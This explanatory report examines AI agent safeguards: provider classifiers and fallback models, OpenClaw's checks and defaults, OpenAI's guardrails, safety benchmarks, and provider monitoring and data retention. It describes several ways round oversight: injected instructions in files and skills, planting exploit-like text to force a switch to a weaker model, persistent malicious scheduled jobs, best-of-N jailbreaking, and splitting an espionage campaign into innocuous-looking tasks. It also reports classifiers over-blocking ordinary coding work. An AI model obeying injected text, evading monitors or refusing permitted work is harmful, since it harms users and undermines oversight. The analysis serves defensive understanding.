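Fallback prevents most of these interruptions from ending the job, but it makes the effect of each mistake last longer. If 0.1 percent of calls are wrongly stopped and a job stays on the fallback model after its first wrong stop, about 18 percent of all calls in 400-call jobs would run on the fallback model on average. An operator that set its rate limit for the fallback model at 0.1 percent of its traffic would have set it far too low.

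Real calls aren't independent. Each request repeats the history, so a passage that triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again, and some projects look more like hacking than others. At the same average rate, this clustering leaves fewer jobs wrongly stopped, but those jobs are stopped repeatedly. The hypothetical rate averages 0.4 wrong stops per job. If they all fell on one job in twenty, that job would have eight and the other nineteen none. The average would be badly misleading for a company that works on network software.

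### Evidence of false positives in 2026

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", which the company made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June, Anthropic added a new cyber classifier to block a technique Amazon's researchers had found for getting past the safeguards. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but Anthropic said it would also flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

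Anthropic has published few numbers on how often this happens. When it launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure includes correct stops, and a session may be a brief chat or a long coding job. If every stop were a mistake and a typical session had about 50 independent calls, 5 percent per session would correspond to 0.1 percent per call. The hypothetical rate above is therefore not absurd, but the launch figure can't confirm it.

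Anthropic's changes to its biology safeguards show how much a provider can reduce unnecessary blocks. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it rewrote the rules for training its classifier to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in its tests. Fable 5 still handed dual-use work such as virology and molecular design to Opus 5, so many of the remaining fallbacks are ones that Anthropic intends but a researcher would consider errors.

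Progress on cyber is harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and adjusted its safety interventions. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic doesn't charge for cyber requests stopped before any output. It charges for such stops only in categories with low measured false positives, which suggests that mistakes are more common in cyber, the category that coding agents are most likely to meet.

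Developers' complaints fit that reading. Rašić (2026) collected several in November in *Personal digital sovereignty*. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, complained that security stops were making it hard to work on Redis with agents, even on tasks unrelated to security. The developer Armin Ronacher asked an agent to download and compile a version of PHP, and the provider blocked the request, citing "violative cyber content". Another developer was fixing a bug in their own password manager when Claude Code switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

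These reports show that the classifiers stop ordinary programming work, including work by well-known developers. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because people don't post about the thousands of requests that went through. Sanfilippo's complaint does support the point about clustering, since it concerns repeated stops on one project.

Operators can reduce the problem by applying for trusted access. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, directs security teams and life scientists to verification programmes with adjusted safeguards. This suits a security company, but most people upgrading a login library don't think of themselves as doing security research and may not qualify.

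### Which model finishes the job

Suppose the developer's company tested its coding agent thoroughly on Fable 5.2. On the 150th call, the library's list of changes triggers the cyber classifier, and Opus 4.8 takes over for the rest of the task. The text and completed tool calls carry over, but the API removes Fable 5.2's reasoning because Opus 4.8 can't process it. The remaining record shows which files the agent changed but not all the reasons, so Opus 4.8 might reverse a deliberate change that looks odd.

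*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that benchmark testers had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. Testers who used Claude Code had to search its logs to find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had answered.

Safeguards can have only a small effect on an agent's average score. On a benchmark of scientific work by agents, Anthropic reports 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities and looser safeguards. But an average over many tasks doesn't show what happens to the few tasks that switch models.

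A fallback can also weaken other protections. When a cybersecurity classifier stops Opus 5, the fallback is Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Opus 4.8 is less likely to provide dangerous hacking help, but it resisted prompt injection less well than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests. The switch can therefore make the agent easier for a stranger to hijack.

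An attacker might be able to cause the switch to the weaker model. Since the classifiers scan web pages and files, someone could plant text there that resembles exploit code, followed by instructions aimed at the weaker model. This attack is hypothetical, but the documented behaviour makes it plausible. The same text could stop an agent that has no fallback.

The obvious remedy is to name the fallback models and test the whole agent on each of them. That adds work to the testing of every new version, and operators will be tempted to skip it for a model that handles only a small share of calls. A simpler protection is to check the model's name before any step that is hard to undo. The coding agent could go on editing and testing with Opus 4.8, then wait for a person before putting the new login page online. Limits in the framework's own code also still apply after the switch.

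For most jobs, stopping at every refusal would be worse than continuing with another model. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight is better off finding a finished upgrade, with a note that another model did the second half, than finding that the agent stopped at call 150.

Anthropic chooses a weaker fallback model for some categories of request and offers none for others, so its routing is part of the safeguard. A general-purpose framework that falls back to the next company on a list isn't designed to make this distinction. The new provider applies its own usage policy, classifiers and data storage rules, and it isn't told that another company declined the conversation. If one provider on the list accepts a type of request, the agent can usually get an answer.

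Sending a refused request to another company's model may be legitimate, since companies set different limits and the first may have made a mistake. But the operator should choose to do so deliberately, after checking that the second provider's terms allow the work and that the customer's data may go there. Outages and refusals need separate rules. In Pydantic AI, that means replacing the default, under which either can send the request to the next company.

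## OpenClaw and the checks an agent framework runs itself

Limits in an agent framework's own code still apply when the agent switches models, as long as they are turned on. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026, has many such limits, and its documentation lists which are on by default. Peter Steinberger founded the project, previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*.

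People install OpenClaw on their own computer or a rented server and give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Microsoft Teams. The operator and the end user are usually the same person. Suppose a wedding photographer runs it on the office computer, which holds the original photographs and the smaller preview copies that clients choose from. The photographer can text the agent from a wedding to have it send last week's couple their previews.

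### How OpenClaw turns a message into an action

A background program called the Gateway receives the photographer's message. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the Gateway transcribes any voice note, finds the right conversation and handles that conversation's messages one at a time. OpenClaw then builds a prompt from its basic instructions, standing files and a list of available add-on skills. The list gives only each skill's name, description and location, so the model has to open a skill's file to read its instructions.

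The operator chooses a main model and an ordered list of fallbacks. When a request fails, OpenClaw tries the operator's other credentials for the same provider before it moves to the next model, according to OpenClaw's *Models CLI*. If the user has picked a different model for one conversation, OpenClaw reports the failure instead of switching. The developers advise against older or weaker models for agents that have tools or read untrusted text.

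Operators can also limit which commands a particular model may run, as OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes. This is useful when a fallback model is more vulnerable to prompt injection than the main one. But the limit depends on the model's name in OpenClaw's settings, so it probably wouldn't take effect when a provider's API switches models on its own servers.

According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), read and write files, use the network and, if it has access to chat channels, message anyone. It can also schedule jobs that keep running after the conversation ends. The developers advise deciding first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and assuming that the model can be manipulated.

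### The checks and their defaults

OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults conservative. They are conservative about who can reach the agent but permissive about what the agent may do.

| Check | By default | What the operator can switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Who may message the agent | Unknown senders need approval; groups must be on a list | A separate conversation for each sender |
| Tool permissions | Broad, including messages from one chat app to another | Lists of allowed and denied tools |
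| Approval of commands | Off: commands run on the computer without a prompt | Approval by a person or an automatic reviewer |
| Sandbox | Off | A closed-off environment for the tools |
| Vetting of skills | OpenClaw's marketplace scans what people publish there | A local policy that can block an installation |

#### Who may message the agent

When an unknown person sends the agent a direct message, they get a pairing code, and the agent ignores their messages until the operator approves the code. The code expires after an hour. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on.

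Everyone the operator approves can use all of the agent's tools. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, their direct messages also go into one shared conversation by default. If the photographer approves an assistant, the assistant may be able to ask the agent what the photographer told it that morning. The developers recommend separate conversations when several people use an agent, and separate installations when those people don't trust each other.

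Pairing, the check that is on by default, does little against prompt injection because it only controls who can give the agent orders. When the photographer asks for a summary of a stranger's email, the stranger's words reach the model without any pairing code.

#### Tools and commands

The operator can allow or deny each tool. For any agent that reads untrusted content, OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* recommends denying the tools that schedule jobs, start or message other agent sessions, or read OpenClaw's own settings. The operator has to add these rules.

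Shell commands have their own setting with five modes. "Deny" blocks them all, "allowlist" runs only those on a list, and "ask" lets a person decide about the rest. In "auto" mode, an automatic reviewer can allow a low- or medium-risk command once, refuse it with a reason, or pass it to a person. The default mode, "full", runs commands without ordinary prompts. The developers describe this default as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator.

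Approvals are fairly strict once the operator turns them on. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an approval covers the exact command and the programs it will start. If an approved program has since been replaced by another, OpenClaw refuses to run the command. It also blocks the command by default if no one is available to answer the prompt. On a Mac, an agent that can use the mouse could approve its own request, so OpenClaw hides the approval window from its own screenshots and stops its built-in screen control while a request is waiting. Other screen-control tools on the same machine can get around this.

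#### The sandbox

When the operator turns on the sandbox, OpenClaw normally runs the agent's tools in a Docker container, which has its own files and processes. The container has no network connection by default and can't access the agent's usual working folder. The operator has to grant access to whatever the job needs, such as the preview folder if the agent is sending previews to a couple.

The Gateway and any tools the operator exempts run outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* says the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary". It still limits the damage when the model makes a mistake, so it is odd that the agent's most powerful tools run without it unless the operator intervenes.

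#### Add-on skills

A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that teaches the agent a new task. Anyone who writes a skill is in effect writing part of the agent's prompt, and any code in the skill may run with access to the user's files and accounts. Many skills come from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace.

The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported in February that ClawHub had begun scanning every skill with VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service. ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each skill's package and looks for a match in VirusTotal's database. If it finds none, it uploads the package to VirusTotal, where a language model examines all of it for behaviour such as downloading outside code or reading sensitive data. ClawHub approves packages that pass, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans everything daily.

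In the announcement, OpenClaw acknowledged that a skill can cause harm through plain-language instructions that match no virus signature. Passing one of ClawHub's later audits doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe, but the audits address this problem by comparing what a skill claims to do with the access it asks for. A request for a blog password makes sense from a skill that publishes blog posts, but not from one that resizes photographs. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, each skill now gets both a verdict and a risk level, because an honest skill may still be able to do a lot of damage.

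These audits take place at the marketplace. On the user's computer, OpenClaw has no built-in scan that blocks dangerous code during installation, although operators can supply their own. Plugins extend the Gateway and run inside its process, so a malicious plugin wouldn't have to escape the sandbox.

A bad skill can also keep causing harm after the task that triggered it ends. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which a skill's instructions cause the model to call a tool, leave altered files in the agent's workspace and then become part of a scheduled job. The agent would repeat the harmful action at every scheduled run without receiving another message.

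### Guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a code library for developers who want to build their own agents. OpenClaw is a finished program with defaults that its users inherit, while the SDK provides parts that a developer has to put in place. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes four of them:

- Input guardrails check the user's request. In OpenAI's example, a small separate agent decides whether a customer is asking a support agent to do maths homework, and stops the run if so.
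- Output guardrails check the final answer.
- Tool guardrails check the arguments or results of a particular tool.
- Human approval pauses the run before a sensitive action.

The developer can mark a tool, such as cancel_order, as needing human approval. When the model calls that tool, the SDK records the request without running the tool and returns the saved state of the task. The developer's application then has to show the request to somebody, record the decision and resume from the saved state. It can do this days later.

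Developers can easily misjudge what these checks cover. If one agent hands work to another, the input guardrail runs only for the first agent and the output guardrail only for the agent that gives the final answer. Some input checks can run alongside the main agent to save time, so the agent may have started work before the check fails. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

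OpenAI gives more detailed advice for cybersecurity agents, and most of it would suit any agent that can do damage. Suppose a company hires a security tester to run certain kinds of test on its staging server until Friday. Those limits are the approved scope. Before each tool call, the framework should compare the target, action, arguments, identity and time with this scope. It should refuse a scan of the company's live server even if the command is otherwise identical, and pause for a person to decide when it is unclear whether a call is in scope.

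A separate reviewer should see the exact action and only the context needed to judge it. This also gives any injected text in the agent's history less chance to influence the reviewer. The reviewer can still make mistakes, so independent limits on files, networks and accounts are also necessary. If the tester's machine can't connect to the live server, a wrong approval won't harm that server. Logs of decisions and results let the company check afterwards what the agent did.

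Finally, the framework should stop when the review times out or breaks down. Otherwise, anyone who could overload the reviewer could get actions through without review. But an overnight job may then still be waiting for a person in the morning, so developers will be tempted to let it continue without review.

OpenAI does not apply this review for developers. Its coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer, but agents built with the SDK don't inherit it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds that trusted access to a model doesn't configure the customer's tools or define the scope of the work.

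### A harmless command in the wrong folder

Suppose the photographer asks OpenClaw to delete October's previews, and the model outputs the command `rm -r october`, which deletes a folder named "october" and everything in it. This does what the photographer wanted if it runs in the preview folder, but in the folder of originals it deletes a month of original wedding photos.

A provider's classifier is unlikely to stop either command, because deleting a folder is ordinary computer work. The provider may not know which folder the command will run in, and it can't check whether the files there are copies. The framework can identify the folder and enforce a rule about it. If the photographer has approved the command with "Always allow here", OpenClaw allows it only in the preview folder and treats the same command elsewhere as new. A sandbox without access to the originals is better still, because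 it protects them even if no one notices the mistake.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a general version of this argument. A system can check a plan against the user's intentions before it acts, but it can check the state of the world only after observing it, and the course of an action only while the action is under way. In the paper's example, a care robot has a sensible plan to visit three rooms, but one of them turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure, which no check of the plan alone could have revealed.

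They also show that if the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three hold is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2, even if their failures are related. For example, if each guarantee holds 99 percent of the time, all three hold together at least 97 percent of the time. Measuring those probabilities for a real agent is still an open problem. The argument shows only that checks must happen at different times, so one company could run all of them, and a framework is well placed to run most.

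Checks run by the framework still miss a lot. A rule that allows a program by name, for example, may also allow harmful uses of that program. An approval prompt helps only if the person reads it. If the agent has permission to send email, most technical checks don't distinguish a message that reveals a client's home address from any other message. The framework also has access only to its own operator's activity, whereas a provider can notice the same attack across many accounts.

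Attackers can hide the harmful part of an attack from the framework as well. *ActBench* (2026) describes attacks in which the framework inspected a file while it was still encoded, and the model then treated the decoded contents as part of its task. A check on the resulting tool call could still catch this, which is a good reason not to rely on scanning incoming text.

### OpenClaw's security failures in 2026

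OpenClaw's developers close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a permission rule, a login or the sandbox. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, since no framework can fix the model. But it means a hijacked agent on the default settings could delete the photographer's originals without the developers counting it as a vulnerability.

The flaws that do count affected several of the checks described above. OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026), a public vulnerability record from March, concerns BlueBubbles, one of the supported message channels. Under a particular configuration, strangers could get past the pairing and allowlist rules, the one area where the defaults are strict. The record links to the code changes that fixed the flaw.

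GitLab's advisory database lists other flaws in the OpenClaw package. In one, the command allowlist checked a command in a different form from the one the computer ran. Another let a skill's installation files go outside their intended folder, and a third could apply the wrong account's rules to an incoming message. In all three cases, the operator could have configured a sensible rule and still not had the protection it was meant to provide.

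Until version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw didn't tie saved "always allow" approvals to a folder. The photographer could have approved a command to delete previews and unknowingly approved the same command in the folder of originals. The update disables those older approvals, so users have to grant them again.

One of the scanners ClawHub uses, from Tencent, can't inspect compiled Python code. ClawHub now rejects skills that contain such code until Tencent releases a fix. This blocks some legitimate skills, but skills no longer pass with compiled code that the scanner couldn't inspect.

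### Experiments that keep the model and change the framework

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a framework's checks can achieve when the model stays the same. The study used DeepSeek-V3.2 in three kinds of framework: a simple loop, an agent whose actions a second agent criticises, and an agent that builds up a memory of skills. Each setup ran 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, once without an attack and once under each of five kinds of attack, for a total of 1,200 runs. The tools were simulated, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the results.

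Their own system, SafeHarness, adds checks throughout the loop. It filters incoming text, has a second model review doubtful tool calls, and limits how often the agent may use each tool. After an attack, it restores an earlier state and removes the most dangerous tools, then returns them if the next few actions are safe. The table shows the results with the model's reasoning mode off. Each cell gives the share of unsafe runs, then the share of tasks that got a meaningful response.

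| Checks | Simple loop | Agent with critic | Agent with skill memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% / 95.3% | 45.0% / 86.5% | 62.0% / 95.3% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 40.7% / 94.7% | 31.9% / 91.8% | 54.2% / 95.3% |
| Filter on input and output | 47.2% / 95.0% | 40.8% / 86.8% | 59.3% / 94.9% |
| Pattern detection and an audit by a second model | 46.8% / 94.7% | 39.7% / 86.8% | 56.7% / 94.9% |
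| SafeHarness | 28.7% / 94.3% | 26.3% / 77.9% | 39.2% / 95.1% |

With no added checks, the share of unsafe runs varied by 17 percentage points depending on the framework. SafeHarness lowered that share by 19 to 23 points, but more than a quarter of runs remained unsafe in every framework. Putting safety rules in the prompt worked better than either of the two ordinary kinds of framework-side filter, even though the model may not follow them.

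It is harder to judge how much SafeHarness interferes with legitimate work. It blocked 1,152 actions in the simple loop, almost one per run, but Lin and colleagues don't report how many of those blocks were mistakes. Responses barely fell in two of the frameworks but dropped by almost 9 points in the one with a critic. Lin and colleagues attribute this drop to blocked unsafe actions, and the share of attacked tasks that were both completed and safe rose in that framework from 48.1 to 59.4 percent. However, refusal is the correct answer for 63 percent of the full benchmark's tasks, so these figures are a poor guide to how annoying SafeHarness would be in everyday work.

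*ActBench* gives a better idea of false alarms. On a set with 300 malicious items, Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 270 but also flagged 90 harmless ones, so a quarter of its alarms were wrong. Another scanner, AgentDoG, raised eight false alarms but caught 167 malicious items. Malicious skills are presumably a much smaller share of a real marketplace, so a larger proportion of either scanner's alarms would be false there. Users who see many false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

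*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested OpenClaw with and without an added approval layer, using 47 attack scenarios and several models. OpenClaw alone stopped 17 to 83 percent of the attacks, depending on the model, and the best result with the approval layer was 91.5 percent. Every configuration remained weak against attempts to escape the sandbox. The paper leaves tests with real people approving actions to future work, so its results don't account for a tired operator who approves everything.

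Other studies disagree about whether the model or the framework matters more. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing the framework could change the attack success rate against the same model more than fourfold. In *ActBench*, the model mattered more. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, every framework tested was vulnerable in at least 73.7 percent of malicious runs, so the best and worst frameworks differed by at most about 26 points. These results are compatible if some models are so easy to manipulate that no ordinary framework can protect them. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) supports this explanation, since it found that framework choice affected safety more for stronger models than for weaker ones.

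*AgentS4D* (2026) tested four frameworks with five models and found that unsafe behaviour was common in all 20 combinations and that no framework was safest with every model. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that OpenClaw did worse than OpenAI's Agents SDK and a similar Google product when several agents worked together. But a model provider's framework isn't always safer. In another of the paper's comparisons, OpenAI's Codex finished more tasks than OpenClaw but was less safe, because the model took many more actions.

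Task success is a poor guide to safety. In *HarnessRisk*, 59 percent of OpenClaw runs were useful but unsafe, compared with 43 percent for the Hermes framework and 38 percent for Nanobot. An operator who judged OpenClaw only by whether it got the work done would have missed most of its unsafe runs.

### Checks that the operator can switch off

The case for putting controls in the framework is that it has the information and can act on it before any damage is done, but the operator can switch those controls off. In OpenClaw, a single command with the preset name "yolo" turns off ordinary approval prompts, and anyone can edit the source code. Controls in model providers' frameworks can be loosened too. Claude Code has a mode that bypasses permission prompts, although Anthropic's *Permission modes* notes that rules denying a particular tool still apply in it.

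How much it matters that users can turn a check off depends on whom the check protects. The photographer has good reason to protect the original photographs, so being able to turn a check off is mostly a convenience. The greater danger is that the photographer never turns it on. Better defaults would help. For example, OpenClaw could ask for approval before running unfamiliar commands unless the user changes that setting.

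Clients are in a weaker position because their addresses and photographs are on the computer, but they can't see its settings, and the photographer saves time by skipping the prompts. In a larger business, an employer can reduce this problem by not letting the people who use the agent change its settings. OpenClaw generally applies the stricter of two policies, one in its own configuration and one on the computer that runs the command, so an administrator can set a limit that a user's chat command won't override. The agent's own access to the settings also needs to be limited, because under the default permissions the agent can have some changes to OpenClaw's configuration made without a person's approval.

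Framework-side checks are almost useless against an operator who wants to do harm. Someone who uses an agent to break into other people's computers will remove any check that gets in the way. The main technical barriers left are the model provider's refusals and account monitoring, which work only if the harmful purpose is visible in the text the provider receives.

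## How model providers monitor agent traffic and block accounts

A model provider can compare traffic across its customers and close the account of an operator who wants to do harm. The operator can't prevent this by editing the framework. But one account may carry requests from thousands of end users, and closing it cuts them all off.

### From a flagged request to a lost account

OpenAI publishes its enforcement rules for API customers. It introduced them with GPT-5, and they currently focus on suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. Classifiers sort requests by risk level. OpenAI's response depends on how often an operator's traffic reaches the high levels and how confident OpenAI is that someone has broken its rules.

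The mildest measure is a delay. OpenAI may hold back a streamed reply while it runs more checks. The text arrives as usual if the checks find no problem; otherwise, the user gets nothing. OpenAI suggests showing a loading symbol during the wait, but that doesn't help an agent working with no one watching. An agent framework with a short time limit might treat the delay as a failure and resend the suspicious request.

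If an operator's traffic repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the operator's access to the model. When it is highly confident that one end user has broken the rules, it can block that user alone. It says it can't currently undo such a block.

The rules differ slightly for models with strong hacking abilities. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily suspend access while it investigates. Operators can appeal to have access restored before "the 7-day period ends", so the seven days seem to be the length of the suspension, not the time allowed for fixing the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating these checks and may flag legitimate security work. If harmless requests are repeatedly blocked, OpenAI asks for the exact message,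 the model, the time and the request's ID, so the framework should log all four.

### One abusive user among 10,000

Who loses access depends largely on whether the operator sends safety identifiers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises operators to hash a username or email address to make each identifier. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string of characters, which is hard to reverse, so OpenAI can recognise a repeat offender without receiving the person's name.

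Suppose a company runs a study agent for 10,000 chemistry students, who together send 200,000 requests a day. One student sends 50 requests a day about making a nerve agent. Those requests are only 0.025 percent of the company's traffic, but they repeatedly reach OpenAI's high risk levels.

| | Without identifiers | With identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI can tell | One company sends 50 dangerous requests a day | One end user sends all 50 |
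| What the company must do | Find the student in its own records, usually within seven days | Look up the student behind the code |
| Who loses access if the requests continue | All 10,000 students | The one student, unless the violations continue under new codes |

Without identifiers, OpenAI can't tell whether the requests come from one student or from 50. The company using OpenAI's model could find out if it kept the students' prompts or ran its own filter. Otherwise, it might have to search for the student by trial and error before the deadline. Identifiers also keep a false alarm about one student from affecting the others.

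Identifiers are useful only if a blocked user can't easily get a new one. Someone who signs up again with another email address gets a new identifier, so OpenAI tells operators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It suggests requiring a login, and says asking for a credit card or identity document reduces the risk further. For visitors who don't log in, the operator can send a session ID, but a persistent abuser may be able to get around a block by starting a new session. OpenAI may still cut off the whole organisation if violations continue.

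Hashing also protects privacy less than it appears to. Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for matches. If two operators hash the same address in the same way, they will send OpenAI the same code, which could connect one person's activity in both products. An operator can avoid this by adding a secret value to each address before hashing it.

OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. They matter most to companies that serve many people through one account. The photographer who runs OpenClaw alone is both the user and the operator, so blocking one also blocks the other.

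### Passing identifiers through a gateway

An operator that uses a gateway needs the gateway to pass the identifier on to the provider. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how one gateway does this. The operator supplies a single identifier, and the gateway puts it in the field each provider expects, which is `safety_identifier` for OpenAI and Meta and `metadata.user_id` for Anthropic. This also works when a cloud reseller hosts an OpenAI or Anthropic model. If a request falls back to another provider, the gateway sends the identifier there too.

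If the provider receives no code, it can't distinguish the abusive student from the other 9,999, and any action it takes may affect all of the operator's traffic. Even with a code, each provider may have to build its own record. A student whom OpenAI has blocked could then start with a clean record when the gateway sends a request to Anthropic.

Vercel's gateway limits identifiers to 64 characters, and in at least one request format it cuts off the rest. OpenAI's Images API accepts up to 128. If an operator sends some requests directly and others through the gateway, a code longer than 64 characters could make one student look like two. OpenAI's identifiers also don't carry over between APIs or sessions, so the framework must attach the code everywhere it builds a request, including in background jobs and subagents.

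### Why zero data retention brings more blocked requests

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and outputs. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps prompts and outputs out of these logs. Trusted access to OpenAI's cyber models doesn't include zero data retention, so security companies have to arrange it separately.

For operators with zero data retention, OpenAI adds request-level blocking to its cybersecurity rules. A single suspicious request may return an error, sometimes in the middle of a streamed reply. The likely reason is that OpenAI can't review the text later, so it has to judge the content while processing the request. With stored traffic, it can let a doubtful request through and have someone read it afterwards alongside the requests around it. OpenAI still applies account-level thresholds to operators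 with zero data retention, so it must be able to count their suspicious requests, even though its staff can't reread them. Zero data retention gives operators more privacy but probably also more mistaken blocks.

Blocking single requests does little against misuse that is spread over several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios and other reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could be innocent, but together they might indicate a planned attack.

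Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026, is meant to catch such combinations while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, as an exception to zero retention.

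OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It may then store their content in encrypted form without human review. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep the content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

### Monitoring the agent as well as the user

These rules are all aimed at people who misuse a model. OpenAI also monitors agents on its Astra models for signs that they have misunderstood an innocent user. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews the model's reasoning and actions when an agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and it can stop the conversation.

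This could help the photographer whose agent is about to delete the original wedding photos. But the review runs alongside the agent's work, so the folder may be gone before the alert arrives. Coverage also depends on how the framework sends its requests. With OpenAI's newer Responses API, the system can stop a conversation if the framework uses one of three features that let OpenAI recognise the next request as part of the same conversation. Without those features, the system can only send alerts. It doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API.

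According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the company can't give operators with zero data retention a detailed explanation of what it detected. These operators have to reconstruct what went wrong from their own records.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic took a stricter approach, requiring 30-day data storage for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform that offers them. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and affected only organisations with zero data retention, since consumers and most business customers already had their data stored. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS enforces such requirements automatically by listing a model as unavailable and blocking requests to it until the customer chooses a permitted retention setting.

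Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation had a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, 300 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier that judges each request alone could misjudge any of the 300, but a system that compares them can recognise the repetition.

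Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires longer storage.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

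Anthropic's best-known example of such a pattern predates the rule. In mid-September 2025 it detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers, and it later concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. The report doesn't give the campaign's start date, so readers can't tell how long the attackers worked before anyone noticed.

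The attackers posed as employees of a legitimate security company and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the work into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Their own framework assigned the tasks, tracked progress and combined the results. Claude therefore never received the whole plan, and neither would a filter that checked one request at a time.

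The attackers' sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign. At its peak, they sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first announced "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later. Claude also took in far more data than it put out, which suggested that it was sorting through stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. Many legitimate agents also send several requests per second, so Anthropic needed to consider the content of the requests as well as their volume.

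The attackers built their own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's framework, and controlled both. Anthropic received the tasks and the results that came back, but it couldn't directly see the records the outer framework kept between tasks or anything the attackers did without Claude. It could ban accounts, but it couldn't shut down the outer framework or stop the attackers from connecting it to another model.

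The campaign is strong evidence that providers need to compare many requests, but weaker evidence for the 30-day rule, because Anthropic caught it almost nine months before the rule took effect. The rule makes a difference only when an attacker's traffic would otherwise go unstored, which could plausibly happen with stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. If the owner of such a key has zero data retention, the thief's traffic would also go unstored without the rule.

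According to the same September 2026 publication, the espionage group's way of working has spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, including lone individuals. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. These bans show steady enforcement, but not how many attackers Anthropic missed.

Some patterns can't be seen even in the full history of one account. Huxiu's *AI大厂，正在互相设防* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Reuters report, describes a letter to US senators in which Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities through 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would be unremarkable for someone who uses Claude at work.

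### Why operators objected

The first objection was that Anthropic had overridden agreements customers had already negotiated. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that using one of the new models would void a customer's zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Customers who wanted to keep zero retention would have to stay on older models or switch providers.

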